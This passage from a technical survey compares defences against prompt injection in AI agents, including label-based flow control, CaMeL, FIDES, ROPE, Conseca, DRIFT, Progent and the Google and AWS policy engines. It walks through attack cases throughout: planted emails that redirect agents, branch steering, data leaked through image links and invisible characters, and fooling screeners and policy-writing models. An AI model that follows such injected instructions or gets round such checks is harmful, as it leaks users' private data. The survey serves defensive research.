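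Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on 40 short agent conversations, half of which contained an untrusted document that the model did not need. The system found the more permissive label in 17 of those 20 cases with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and in 19 with the 70-billion-parameter version. Asking the models which documents had mattered worked in 9 cases with the smaller model and 16 with the larger one. The method did less well on longer texts. In a set of questions about news articles, it improved the label in 57% of the cases where improvement was possible when using the smaller model, and in 39% when using the larger one.

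These are old models, and the tests measured the accuracy of labels, not resistance to attackers. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could add distracting text that prevents the system from improving the label. The system also makes another model call for each label it tries. This adds few calls when there are only two labels, but in the worst case the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of documents.

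RTBAS, which Zhong and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a screener to pick out the parts of the conversation that seem relevant to the next step before the model takes it. RTBAS joins the labels of those parts and redacts everything with a label more restrictive than the joined one. The model then uses what is left to choose its next tool call. If the call breaks the policy, RTBAS asks the user for approval. The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output.

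In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) object that a model-based judgment of this kind exposes the agent to injected content, since the screener has to read it. Zhong and colleagues had already argued that a screener's mistakes cannot compromise security, and their design largely supports this claim. If the outsider's email leads the screener to label it irrelevant, RTBAS hides it from the model. If the email leads the screener to label it relevant, RTBAS treats the next tool call as untrusted and requires approval. The attacker can still trigger needless requests for approval, and a tired user may eventually grant one.

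Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and skipped every call that would have needed approval. RTBAS stopped all the attacks that broke its policy. One injection got through in text that the user had written, which carried a trusted label. Under attack, the agent completed almost as many tasks with RTBAS as it did without a defence. Without an attack, the completion rate fell by 10% with the language-model screener and by 7.4% with the attention-based one. The attention-based screener had an advantage because they trained it on 40 cases from the same benchmark.

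The Slack tasks were the exception. The agent completed only 22% of them with the language-model screener and 33% with the other screener. Many of these tasks involve reading an untrusted website and acting on its contents, so no screener can leave out the untrusted text. Running the screener also roughly doubled the cost and time of the banking tasks.

To test RTBAS without an attacker, Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks involving private data such as passport and card numbers. Asking the user before every call led to unnecessary requests in 11 tasks, compared with 3 for the language-model screener. The screener also missed 4 tasks in which a request was needed. In those cases RTBAS withholds the private data, so the likely result is a failed task rather than a leak.

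*GIF* (2026) proposes measuring how much information flows from each passage to the output, instead of deciding only whether the passage mattered. It makes small changes to the model's internal representation of each passage and measures how far the distribution of possible outputs shifts. A policy can then allow flows below a threshold. Unlike redaction, this leaves passages with little measured influence in the model's input, so the protection depends on accurate measurement.

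### Rules about the origin of each value

Ma and colleagues take another route with ROPE. They do not give the conversation a label. Instead, they check whether each sensitive value in a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment, appears in a source that the user's request makes acceptable. Three kinds of source can qualify:

- the user's request and verified identity, including the user's own email address
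- content from an authenticated source that the user named, such as mail from Alice's verified address
- the user's own records, such as a shop's log of past orders

Each sensitive parameter has a rule that limits which of these sources may supply its value. Other rules fix the value in advance, or block an irreversible action unless the user named its target. The rules do not restrict text that the agent composes, such as the body of an email. A language model called the router selects the rules before the task begins, using only the user's request, trusted account information and a table of default rules. Ordinary code then records where each piece of content came from and checks the values against the rules.

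The value has to appear whole in an accepted source. For example, a trusted text that mentions `notevil.com` does not authorise `evil.com`. ROPE also rejects values found only in a file or web page that it cannot trace to an authenticated author, even if the user named that file, because anyone may have written in it.

In the Project X task, the router could fix the recipient as the manager's address if the account information contains it. The agent could then send the summary even after reading the outsider's email, whereas the trusted-action policy forbids this. If the injection made the agent try to email the outsider, ROPE would block the email because the outsider's address doesn't appear in any accepted source.

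Ma and colleagues prove that, if the records are correct and the list of sensitive parameters is complete, no value found only in attacker-writable content can reach a parameter guarded by an origin rule. Rewording an injection also cannot change ROPE's decision about a given value. But ROPE does not track how the model arrived at the value, so an injection can still make the agent pick the wrong one of two accepted addresses. ROPE also does not track who is allowed to read the text in an email, so an injection could make the agent send the manager a private message that the manager should not see.

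Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks require an agent to change its plan as it reads new data. They also replaced the router with fixed rules to find out how much it helped. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Rules | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.7% | 49.6% |
| Any value the agent has found | 35.0% | 30.6% |
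| Router chooses rules for each task | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Default rules for every task | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Only values from the user's request | 18.3% | 0.0% |

The router recovers much of the usefulness that strict rules lose, but it has to be a capable model. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. When they used Gemini 3 Flash instead, it relaxed the default rules far more often, which raised the attack success rate to 5.8%.

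An automated attacker that kept rewriting its injections had almost no further success against ROPE. Ma and colleagues also tested ROPE with three models on attacks from AgentLAB, the benchmark of spread-out injections on which ToolFence did badly, and no attack succeeded. Spreading an injection over several records does not change where the attacker's account number came from.

Across all the models and both benchmarks, 51 of the standard attacks succeeded. In 23 of them, the agent's reply to the user recommended a hotel that the attacker was promoting, so there was no tool call to block. In another 21, the agent sent the attacker's content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the remaining 7, the user had let a sensitive value come entirely from content that an attacker could edit.

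Leaving a value to such content also caused most of ROPE's mistaken refusals. In the runs without an attack, ROPE blocked at least one call in 96 of the failed tasks. In 83 of these, the correct value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written. For example, one user asks the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The account number appears only in the bill, so ROPE refuses the payment.

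## How can an agent work on text that its planner never reads?

The trusted-action policy blocks the Project X summary because the planner, the model that chooses the next tool call, has read the outsider's email. But the planner doesn't need to read the emails. It can search the mailbox, have another model summarise the results and send the summary on without reading it.

### The Dual LLM pattern

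In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model, or planner, takes the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller, which is ordinary software, passes messages between the models and runs the tool calls. It stores untrusted text in variables and gives the planner only the variables' names.

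The Project X task would go like this:

1. The planner requests `search_emails` for "Project X". The controller runs the search, stores the emails as `$VAR1` and gives the planner that name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the emails into the prompt and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The planner requests `send_email` with the manager's address as the recipient and `$VAR2` as the body. The controller inserts the summary and sends the email.

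Only the quarantined model reads the outsider's instruction to forward a private message, and it has no tool for forwarding anything. It might copy the instruction into its summary, but the planner sees only the name `$VAR2`. This protection fails if the controller passes the quarantined model's free text to the planner, since the text may contain the injection. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories and the controller can check that its answer is on the list before passing it on.

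Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. The user also reads what the quarantined model writes, so an injection could make that model encode private emails as gibberish and tell the user to paste the result into a website to get a funny picture. Displaying an answer can also leak data. If the answer includes an image whose web address contains private text, the user's software sends that text to the attacker's server when it loads the image. Willison therefore wanted assistants to show links only to approved sites, with similar controls on images.

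### A correct plan with the wrong recipient

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich pointed out a flaw that Willison says he had not seen. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, adding that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. The planner correctly decides to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. The planner never reads the notes, but the quarantined model does, so anyone who can write in them can plant an instruction telling that model to return a different address. The controller will then send the document to the attacker.

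*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection. Control-flow integrity means that the planner alone determines which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that determine which branch the plan takes. The Dual LLM pattern provides only control-flow integrity.

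The Project X task avoids the flaw because the manager's address comes from the company directory. If the user had asked the assistant to send the summary to whoever the emails named as project leader, the outsider's email could have supplied the address.

### CaMeL: a program that tracks its data

The same researchers designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to fix this. Before the agent reads any untrusted data, the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program, records what each value was derived from and checks a policy before each tool call.

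Willison gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. Slightly adapted, the program is:

```
mail    = get_last_email()
address = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", mail, type=EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Reminder", body="See you tomorrow.")
```

The interpreter runs it one line at a time:

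1. The policy always allows `get_last_email`. The interpreter stores the result as `mail` and records that it came from an untrusted source.
2. The quarantined model reads `mail` and has to return an email address. The interpreter records that `address` comes from `mail`, so `address` is untrusted too.
3. The policy for `send_email` requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already list the address as trusted, the interpreter sends the email. If they don't, it can ask the user for approval.

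Suppose the latest email contains an injection, and the quarantined model returns `eve@attacker.example`. This meets the requirement that the output be a valid email address. But the address came from an untrusted email and is not on the user's list, so the policy makes the interpreter ask the user before sending anything. An injection could still choose the wrong person from the list, and the interpreter would then send the reminder to that contact without asking the user.

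CaMeL gives each value tags, called capabilities, that list its sources and permitted readers, much like the labels in the labelled agent loop (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A policy is a Python function that receives the requested tool call and its tags, and returns a decision with a reason. Since each value has its own tags, an untrusted email does not restrict later calls that use nothing from it.

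For the Project X task, the planner could write:

```
mails   = search_emails("Project X")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these emails.", mails)
send_email(recipient="manager@firm.example", body=summary)
```

The recipient is trusted because the planner wrote the address into the program before the search. The summary is untrusted, but the policy can allow untrusted text in the body of an email. If the search returned an email that the manager may not read, an interpreter enforcing the permitted-flow policy would stop the message or ask for approval, whereas a Dual LLM controller would send it.

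CaMeL can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be smaller and may run on the user's own computer. If it does, the company that runs the planner sees the user's request but none of the emails.

The attacker cannot add steps to the program, but can sometimes choose between existing ones. A program may contain a branch, such as "if an email asks for a meeting, create an event", and the quarantined model's answer determines whether that branch runs. Foerster and colleagues use the term "branch steering" for attacks that manipulate this choice.

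Foerster and colleagues studied branch steering in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Because the planner cannot see the screen, its programs need branches for cookie notices, failed clicks and other surprises. They had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The agent followed the steps the planner had written for real cookie notices, clicked on the advertisement and opened the attacker's website. The researchers left out CaMeL's policies in these tests because the coordinates in `click(x, y)` don't show what is being clicked. In an email agent, by contrast, a policy can check the recipient whichever branch the program takes.

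### FIDES: hiding less and opening variables

CaMeL's planner has to finish its program before the tools return any results. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, so its planner chooses one tool call at a time and can react to the results it is allowed to read.

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to hide data only if showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. In the Project X search, the planner could read the two colleagues' emails but would see a name such as `#search_emails_0.body#` in place of the outsider's text. FIDES can decide separately for each field, so it may show an email's date while hiding its subject and body. The method can also hide confidential data, but in their tests Costa and colleagues hid only untrusted data and relied on policies to protect secrets.

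The conversation stays trusted because the planner has not read the outsider's text. When the planner uses a variable in a tool call, FIDES inserts the contents with their original label. A policy can therefore require a trusted recipient while accepting an untrusted message body.

Sometimes the planner cannot continue without knowing what a variable contains. It can open the variable with a tool called `inspect`, but this makes the conversation untrusted, which restricts later actions. In a later agent based on FIDES, Kolluri and colleagues require the planner to explain why it needs to open a variable and which tool calls it expects to make afterwards. If the planner opens a variable without the user's endorsement, the agent reveals all the others too, because hiding them no longer keeps the conversation trusted.

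Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced an experimental version of FIDES in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. By default, the framework replaces untrusted tool results with variables, and a quarantined model summarises or classifies the results. The planner then works from summaries instead of the original text. Developers can turn this off and rely on policy checks alone.

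If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, the framework treats them as trusted and public. An injection in those results would reach the planner, and the conversation would still count as trusted. This default is the opposite of fail-safe, and Microsoft has asked developers whether it should be stricter.

### Why a yes or no is safer than free text

Suppose a user asks an agent to read the three latest emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The planner cannot choose the next step without learning something from the emails, but a yes or no is enough. Costa and colleagues describe how FIDES would handle this:

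1. The planner calls `read_emails`, and FIDES stores the untrusted emails in a variable.
2. The planner uses a tool called `query_llm` to ask the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request. It requires a Boolean answer, which can only be true or false.
3. The planner opens the answer.
4. If the answer is true, the planner asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
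5. The planner calls `set_event` with that variable, without opening it.

FIDES can enforce the answer's type through constrained decoding. As the quarantined model writes, the software allows only tokens that keep the answer in the required format. An injection can still make the model give a wrong answer, but it cannot make the model reply with a sentence.

FIDES adds this type to the data's label and orders the types by how much information they can carry:

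```
bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string
```

An enum is a choice from a fixed list of n options, so it conveys at most log₂ n bits, which is one bit for a yes or no and about 1.6 bits for three options. A string has no such limit and can contain an instruction to forward the top message to an outsider, whereas a Boolean can only select between two options the planner already has. A policy can therefore allow consequential actions after the planner has read an untrusted Boolean but block them after it has read an untrusted string.

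In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) also let integers, decimal numbers and choices from a vetted list reach the planner. In their shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The planner receives the median scores and the number of reviews. Instructions hidden in a review can change that review's scores, but the planner never reads the instructions.

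Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists because a long list of numbers could encode a message. A single very large integer could do so too, so a score from 0 to 10 is safer than an integer with no size limit.

An attacker who controls only a yes-or-no answer can still do a lot of damage if, for example, a yes leads to a payment. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading answers from their threat model, and Costa and colleagues argue only that a Boolean alone is unlikely to lead to a prompt injection. Developers therefore have to consider what each possible answer would trigger as well as how much information it can carry.

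Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) object in *The LLMbda Calculus* that exceptions for small answers are hard to audit, because someone reviewing a session cannot tell whether a particular "yes" was an acceptable exception or a real leak. They also note that FIDES's evaluation did not use the exception. Costa and colleagues left out constrained decoding because most AgentDojo tasks did not need it, so their test results are not evidence that restricted answers are safe. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes the company's work on putting these ideas into products, lists constrained decoding as a future direction.

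### What an attacker can still influence

All three designs can complete the Project X task without letting the outsider's email redirect the summary. They give the attacker different opportunities in other tasks:

| | Dual LLM | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the planner chooses actions | One step at a time | Once, before the agent reads any data | One step at a time |
| Untrusted data the planner reads | Only choices from a fixed list | None | None until it opens a variable |
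| Recipient's address comes from an untrusted email | Agent sends the message | Policy can block it | Policy can block it |
| Recipient may not read some of the data | Agent sends the message | Policy can block it | Policy can block it |
| Injection changes the wording of a summary | Possible | Possible | Possible |

According to Narisetty and colleagues, developers have to rebuild an existing agent to use Dual LLM, rewrite it to use CaMeL, or adopt a new planner to use FIDES.

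An outsider can still influence the wording of the summary because the quarantined model has to read their email. Costa and colleagues note that an injection could make the model return an empty summary. If this matters, they suggest requiring every argument to be trusted, but that would again block honest summaries too. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that the attacker could use the email to send false instructions or a further prompt injection to the user's co-workers.

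An injection could also make the quarantined model hide private information in a message using invisible characters. This is particularly dangerous when the user asks the assistant to answer an email from the attacker, since the user may review the reply and see nothing wrong. CaMeL and FIDES can stop the leak if the policy checks whether the recipient is permitted to read the information, because their labels do not depend on whether the private text is visible.

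*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyses the worst case, in which the attacker decides how the quarantined model answers. The answer may then depend on anything in the query, including secrets, so giving the model less data reduces what the attacker can do.

An agent can give each document to a separate copy of the quarantined model, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the map-reduce pattern. In their example, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. Each copy reads one file and reports only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file may be wrongly included, but it cannot affect the decision about any other file.

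The Project X assistant could summarise each email separately in the same way. The outsider's email could then distort only its own part of the summary, as long as ordinary code joined the parts. If another model rewrote the parts as a single text, the injection might survive in the outsider's part and affect the rest.

### Side channels

Even if a policy controls everything an agent sends, the agent's behaviour may still leak information. An observer might learn something from how long a reply takes, the number of requests or an error message after a blocked call. Security researchers call these indirect routes side channels.

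Garby and colleagues describe two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. First, the interpreter marks a value as secret if a program changes it because of a secret, but not if the program leaves it unchanged for that reason, even though the lack of a change also reveals information. Second, the interpreter does not track the ordinary code that restarts a failed program. Whether the policy blocked a program can reveal one bit about a secret, which may not matter much, but repeated attempts can reveal more.

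An agent's security can therefore depend on what the attacker can observe. Dongol proves this for an agent that needs the user's approval for the exact text of each reply. An injection reveals nothing extra to an attacker who sees only the contents and order of the messages, but an attacker who also sees when the agent sends them can learn whether a piece of private data matches the approved reply.

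## Who writes the policy, and can a language model do it?

A policy engine can only enforce rules that somebody has written. To write good rules for the Project X task, the author has to know that `send_email` has a `cc` field, that the company keeps this kind of business internal, that the user wants to send one summary to one person, and who that person is. Usually no single person knows all of this.

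The developer knows what each tool does and which arguments are dangerous, but not what users will ask for. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) points out that the same function may need different rules depending on what the user wants. In its proposed system, CSAgent, developers or model-based tools write separate rules for different user intentions during development. How well this works depends on how well they can predict those intentions.

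The administrator knows who works at the organisation, which data is confidential and how large a refund staff may approve. But the administrator's rules have to suit every employee and task. A ban on email to outsiders would stop the outsider's attack in the Project X case, but an injection could still make the agent send a private message to the wrong colleague.

The user knows the task and the right recipient, but rarely knows the tools' parameters or wants to write rules. Asking users to confirm actions instead has worked poorly. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, cite research showing that users often grant phone permissions too freely to get an app working.

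A language model can read the tools' documentation and the user's request, and draft rules for that one request in a minute or two. Somebody has to supply any facts about the organisation that the rules depend on, and the draft can contain mistakes. If the model also reads text from an attacker, it is vulnerable to prompt injection like any other model.

### Conseca: rules written from trusted information

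Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, has a language model write a new policy for every request. It works like this:

1. The policy model receives the request, the tools' documentation, some example policies and the trusted context, which is information that the developer considers safe from attackers.
2. For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and a reason in plain English.
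3. The agent starts work and reads whatever it needs, including untrusted emails.
4. Ordinary code checks each tool call against the policy. If the code blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

The agent's own model may still follow injected instructions, but the policy model never receives the emails, so those instructions cannot change the rules.

In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, Alice asks her agent to get her unread emails and forward any about urgent vulnerabilities to the engineer on call. The trusted context includes users' names and email addresses. Slightly simplified, the policy is:

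```
send_email     allowed if sender matches     alice
                          recipient matches  .*@work\.com
                          subject matches    .*urgent.*
delete_email   not allowed
mkdir          not allowed
```

The first rule exists because Alice needs to forward urgent emails, so the recipient must be on the work email list. The second exists because the task does not involve deleting emails.

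This policy stops an injection from emptying Alice's mailbox, but it lets the agent forward email to any company address, not only to the engineer on call, because the policy model had a list of addresses but no rota. A colleague who planted an instruction to forward the vulnerability reports to himself would get any report with "urgent" in the subject line. The pattern is also looser than the reason given for it, since it accepts `eve@work.com.attacker.net`, which is not on any work email list. Comparing the rule with its reason could reveal this mistake, and Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, which could be automated, to make that comparison. Developers can also ask users to approve a policy before the agent starts.

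More trusted context would allow tighter rules, but each addition could give attackers another way in. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that even an email address can be long enough to hold instructions. Their prototype also trusts file names, and a stranger can often choose the name of an attachment that the user later saves.

They tested the prototype with Gemini 1.5 Pro on 20 office tasks, such as backing up important files by email, and ran each task five times. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee.

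| Policy | Average tasks completed | Blocked inappropriate forwarding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 of 20 | No |
| Everything except deletion | 12.2 of 20 | No |
| No changes to files or mail | 0.0 of 20 | Yes |
| Written by Conseca for each task | 12.0 of 20 | Yes |

Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This result is promising, but the test was small and used only one planted email, with no attacker who adapted to the policies.

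Writing a policy is harder when the right actions depend on data that the agent has yet to read, as when a user asks it to do whatever the manager's email requests. The model that writes the policy cannot read the email, so the policy is a guess. It may forbid a tool the task needs or allow far more than necessary.

### Plans that can change

One way to handle such tasks is to write a strict policy at the start and relax it when necessary. In *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), before the agent reads any outside data, a model plans the shortest sequence of tool calls that would complete the user's request. It also writes a checklist of the arguments each call should have and which earlier results they should come from. If the user asks for a flight from Paris to London, the checklist fixes both cities, so an injection cannot use the same booking tool to buy a flight from London to New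 York.

For the Project X task, the plan would be `search_emails` followed by `send_email`, with the manager as the recipient. When the agent requests a call that departs from the plan, a component called the validator handles it according to the kind of tool:

- It approves tools that only read data.
- For tools that change data or contact other people, it asks a language model whether the call fits the user's original request. If so, DRIFT adds the call to the plan. If not, it asks the user.

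A third component, the isolator, is a language model that checks tool results for instructions that conflict with the user's request. Ordinary software then removes those instructions before the agent stores the results in its memory.

Li and colleagues added these parts one at a time to an agent running GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo. They counted every request for the user's approval as a refusal.

| Version | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
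|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.55% | 48.27% | 30.67% |
| Fixed plan and checklist | 43.22% | 36.17% | 2.14% |
| With validator | 58.48% | 45.82% | 5.41% |
| With validator and isolator | 57.29% | 50.93% | 1.35% |

The fixed plan provided most of the protection but reduced the useful work by about a third. It did worst on tasks that needed three or more calls. The validator recovered about three-quarters of the lost tasks, but it also let more attacks through. Automatically approving reading tools is a weakness in itself, because an agent can leak private text by including it in the address of a web page it requests.

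The isolator brought the attack success rate back down, but it is a detector and has to read the attacker's text. Li and colleagues tried to fool it with a hand-written message saying that the text contained no conflicting instructions, and with an automated method that repeatedly rewrote the injections. Each raised the attack success rate to only about 2%. They did not attack the validator, which they considered out of the attacker's reach. However, the validator checks calls requested by an agent that may already be following an injection, so the attacker can influence part of its input.

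### When the policy writer reads the attacker's text

Progent, the policy engine with allow and forbid rules, goes further and lets a model rewrite the rules during the task. Shi and colleagues call this model the updater. In their to-do list example, the policy changes as follows:

1. The first policy lets the agent search only for Alice's email with the subject "TODOs for the week".
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the updater allows the agent to read recent mail, look up the user's Slack account and post a message.
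3. The lookup returns the account name `alice`, and the updater restricts posts to that account.
4. One of the recent emails tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the updater, it proposes allowing `send_email`.

An attacker who can fool both the updater and the agent's model can get the rule changed, and the policy engine will then permit the attack.

Progent has two safeguards for policy updates. First, a model decides, without seeing a tool call's result, whether the call could justify an update, so many results never reach the updater. Then a program called a solver checks whether the proposed policy would permit anything the old one did not. Progent applies the update automatically if it only removes permissions, and otherwise requires approval.

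But the solver cannot distinguish a legitimate new permission from a malicious one. The Slack permissions in step 2 and the email permission in step 4 both expand what the policy allows and come from the text of an email. Somebody has to recognise that the user asked the agent to follow the first email but did not ask it to follow the second.

Shi and colleagues tested a setup in which every policy update was approved automatically. They used injected text to tell the updater to permit the attacker's tools, and they also used AgentVigil, an automated attacker. The attack success rate rose only slightly, which suggests that GPT-4o, the model they used as the updater, recognised most of these attempts, but a model's resistance to injection is not guaranteed.

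Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, try to avoid this problem by restricting which text can lead to new permissions. Their system, from some of the same researchers as Conseca, has a model write the permitted sequences of tool calls before the agent starts. Where the user has handed part of the task over to some document, the model leaves a hole in the policy. For the request "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", it writes:

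```
get_page(url="todo.io/bob")@todo . defer(gen_todo)
```

At first, the agent may fetch only that page, and Sapien stores the result as `todo`. The dot means "followed by", and `defer` marks the part of the policy still to be written. Sapien then gives the page's contents to the policy model as though the user had typed them, and the model writes rules for the rest of the task. If the list asks the agent to forward an invoice to the accounts department and send Alice a summary of some notes, the new rules permit one message to each.

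When a user's request leaves the instructions to a to-do list, an injection in an email that the agent reads along the way cannot supply them, because the user did not ask the agent to take instructions from that email. An attacker who can edit the list still can. Tiffany and colleagues reply that such an attacker doesn't need a prompt injection and can simply add a task. This fairly describes what the user asked for, but it does little to help a user who did not know that others could edit the list.

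### How model-written rules compare with hand-written ones

In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, the policy that the model wrote at the start of each task cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5% without any updates. Shi and colleagues had written a few rules by hand to allow harmless reading tools, but none that forbade anything, so the protection came from the model's choices. With updates, the rate fell to 1.0% even when Progent approved every request for more permissions, because only 6% of updates were such requests and most made the policy stricter.

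The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and each request for more permissions. Shi and colleagues assumed a careful reviewer who would never allow payments to just anyone and would recognise a malicious address.

The gap between model and human authors was wider on Agent Security Bench (ASB). Agents carried out 70.3% of the attacks with no defence, 3.9% under model-written policies and 0% under hand-written ones. Most of the attacks that succeeded under model-written policies seemed relevant to the user's task and used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues believe a person would also struggle to tell the tools apart without knowing in advance which ones to trust.

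The hand-written rules therefore probably did better because the people who wrote them had that knowledge, not because people are better at writing rules. A company could give a model the same advantage by supplying a list of approved tools. The result is also weak evidence of how well a busy administrator would do, since the rule writers knew the benchmark.

Newer models make few outright mistakes on short tasks. Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien with four 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They assumed that the attacker controlled the agent completely and could fool any model that read untrusted text, then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of the attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model. Model-written lists of permitted tools, with no conditions on arguments,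 ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%.

They traced the remaining AgentDojo attacks to three causes:

- In 82.1% of cases, only the meaning of some text separated the attack from legitimate work. Usually the attacker's content was in a message, a file or the agent's final answer.
- In 16.1%, the policy left reading tools unrestricted so that the agent could explore, and the attacker needed only to make it visit a web page.
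- In 1.8%, the model could have written a tighter rule but didn't. One policy fixed which scheduled payment the agent could change but not the new recipient. Another misspelled a parameter's name, so the condition never applied to the real one.

Careless rules were more common on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with over 600 tools, where they accounted for 16% of the successful attacks. Often the policy named a folder or a code repository instead of one file, so the attacker could change the other files there. On the full benchmark, policies written by Gemini 3.8 Flash ruled out 64.6% of attacks, which Tiffany and colleagues had designed to use the same tools as the user's task.

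Models also write rules that are too strict, usually because they have not seen the data. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database entry was "London Luxury". Writing the policy also added between 43 and 100 seconds to each AgentDojo task, roughly two-thirds of the total running time.

Cardei, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Only What You've Signed Up For*, separate the quality of a policy from the quality of its enforcement. Their agents use diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. At each step, their software forces the tool's name and sensitive arguments to comply with the policy. No attack succeeded when they supplied correct policies, but when a language model chose the policies, the protection depended on how accurately it chose.

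### Rules in plain English at Google and Amazon

Google and Amazon both sell policy engines that let administrators write rules in plain English. In Google's product, a language model decides whether each tool call may run. In Amazon's, a model can help write the rules, but ordinary code makes the decision.

*Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* (UMass Amherst) reports that Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform now uses Tsai and Bagdasarian's design. Like Conseca, the platform checks each tool call against the user's request, but a model judges the call, whereas Conseca turns the request into fixed rules that code enforces. According to Google Cloud, the model reads the request, the conversation history, the available tools, the administrator's rules and the proposed call, then returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A gateway between the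 agent and its model removes any denied call.

An administrator might write that the agent must not process refunds above $75. If a customer asks for a refund on an $89 order, the model should deny the call. The rule can cover all of an agent's tools or only one. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* limits it to 5,000 characters. Google Cloud can also test rules without enforcing them.

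Administrators can use plain English for rules that are hard to write as code, such as requiring the agent to verify an approval before it submits an invoice. But a model has to interpret the rule for every call, even when the rule is a $75 limit that code could check exactly. Google Cloud advises against weak phrases such as "try to avoid", because wording affects the model's judgment. If the conversation history includes the text of emails or web pages, an injection can also reach the model that is supposed to block it. Google Cloud presents the model's check as an addition to ordinary access controls, not a replacement.

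Amazon's service became generally available in March 2026, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced. It is aimed at security, compliance and operations teams, who can set rules without changing the agent's code. They can write the rules in Cedar, Amazon's policy language, or describe them in English and have the service convert them. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives the example of allowing the user `refund-agent` to process refunds of less than $500. The central part of the Cedar version is:

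```
permit(...) when {
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

Ordinary code checks this condition at a gateway outside the agent, so an injection cannot make $600 pass as less than $500. Like Progent, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits and gives forbid rules priority over permit rules.

The conversion can still go wrong if the English is unclear. AWS warns against conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable", which give the model no number to put in the rule, and against "A or B and C", which has two possible meanings. But the administrator can read the Cedar version before using it, and the rule then means the same thing for every call. AWS has since extended the service to cover rules about the order and frequency of tool calls, written in a language called Dogwood. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language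 in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a tool that converts whole policy documents into such rules.

Amazon's refund rule has no access to the user's request. If an injection makes the agent refund $400 to the wrong customer, the rule allows it because the caller and the amount both meet its conditions. Google's model might detect that nobody requested that refund, but an attacker might also manipulate it into approving one.

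## How can a policy be checked before it is relied on?

Before an organisation relies on a policy, it needs to check whether the engine enforces the policy on every tool call, whether the rules have the property their author claims, and whether that property is what people wanted. For the Project X task, the claimed property might be that the agent can email only the manager. If the agent can also send data with a shell command, the engine does not cover every call. If the rule's address pattern also matches other people's addresses, the property is false. And if the company directory still lists the user's previous manager, the agent could send the summary to the wrong person even though the property is true and the engine enforces it.

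A policy can do well in an enforcement test and still be wrong. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a checker that uses rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The paper reports that on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, while the checker let no forbidden calls through. Because the same policy defined which calls counted as forbidden, this test could not reveal a mistake in the policy.

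### Comparing an old policy with a new one

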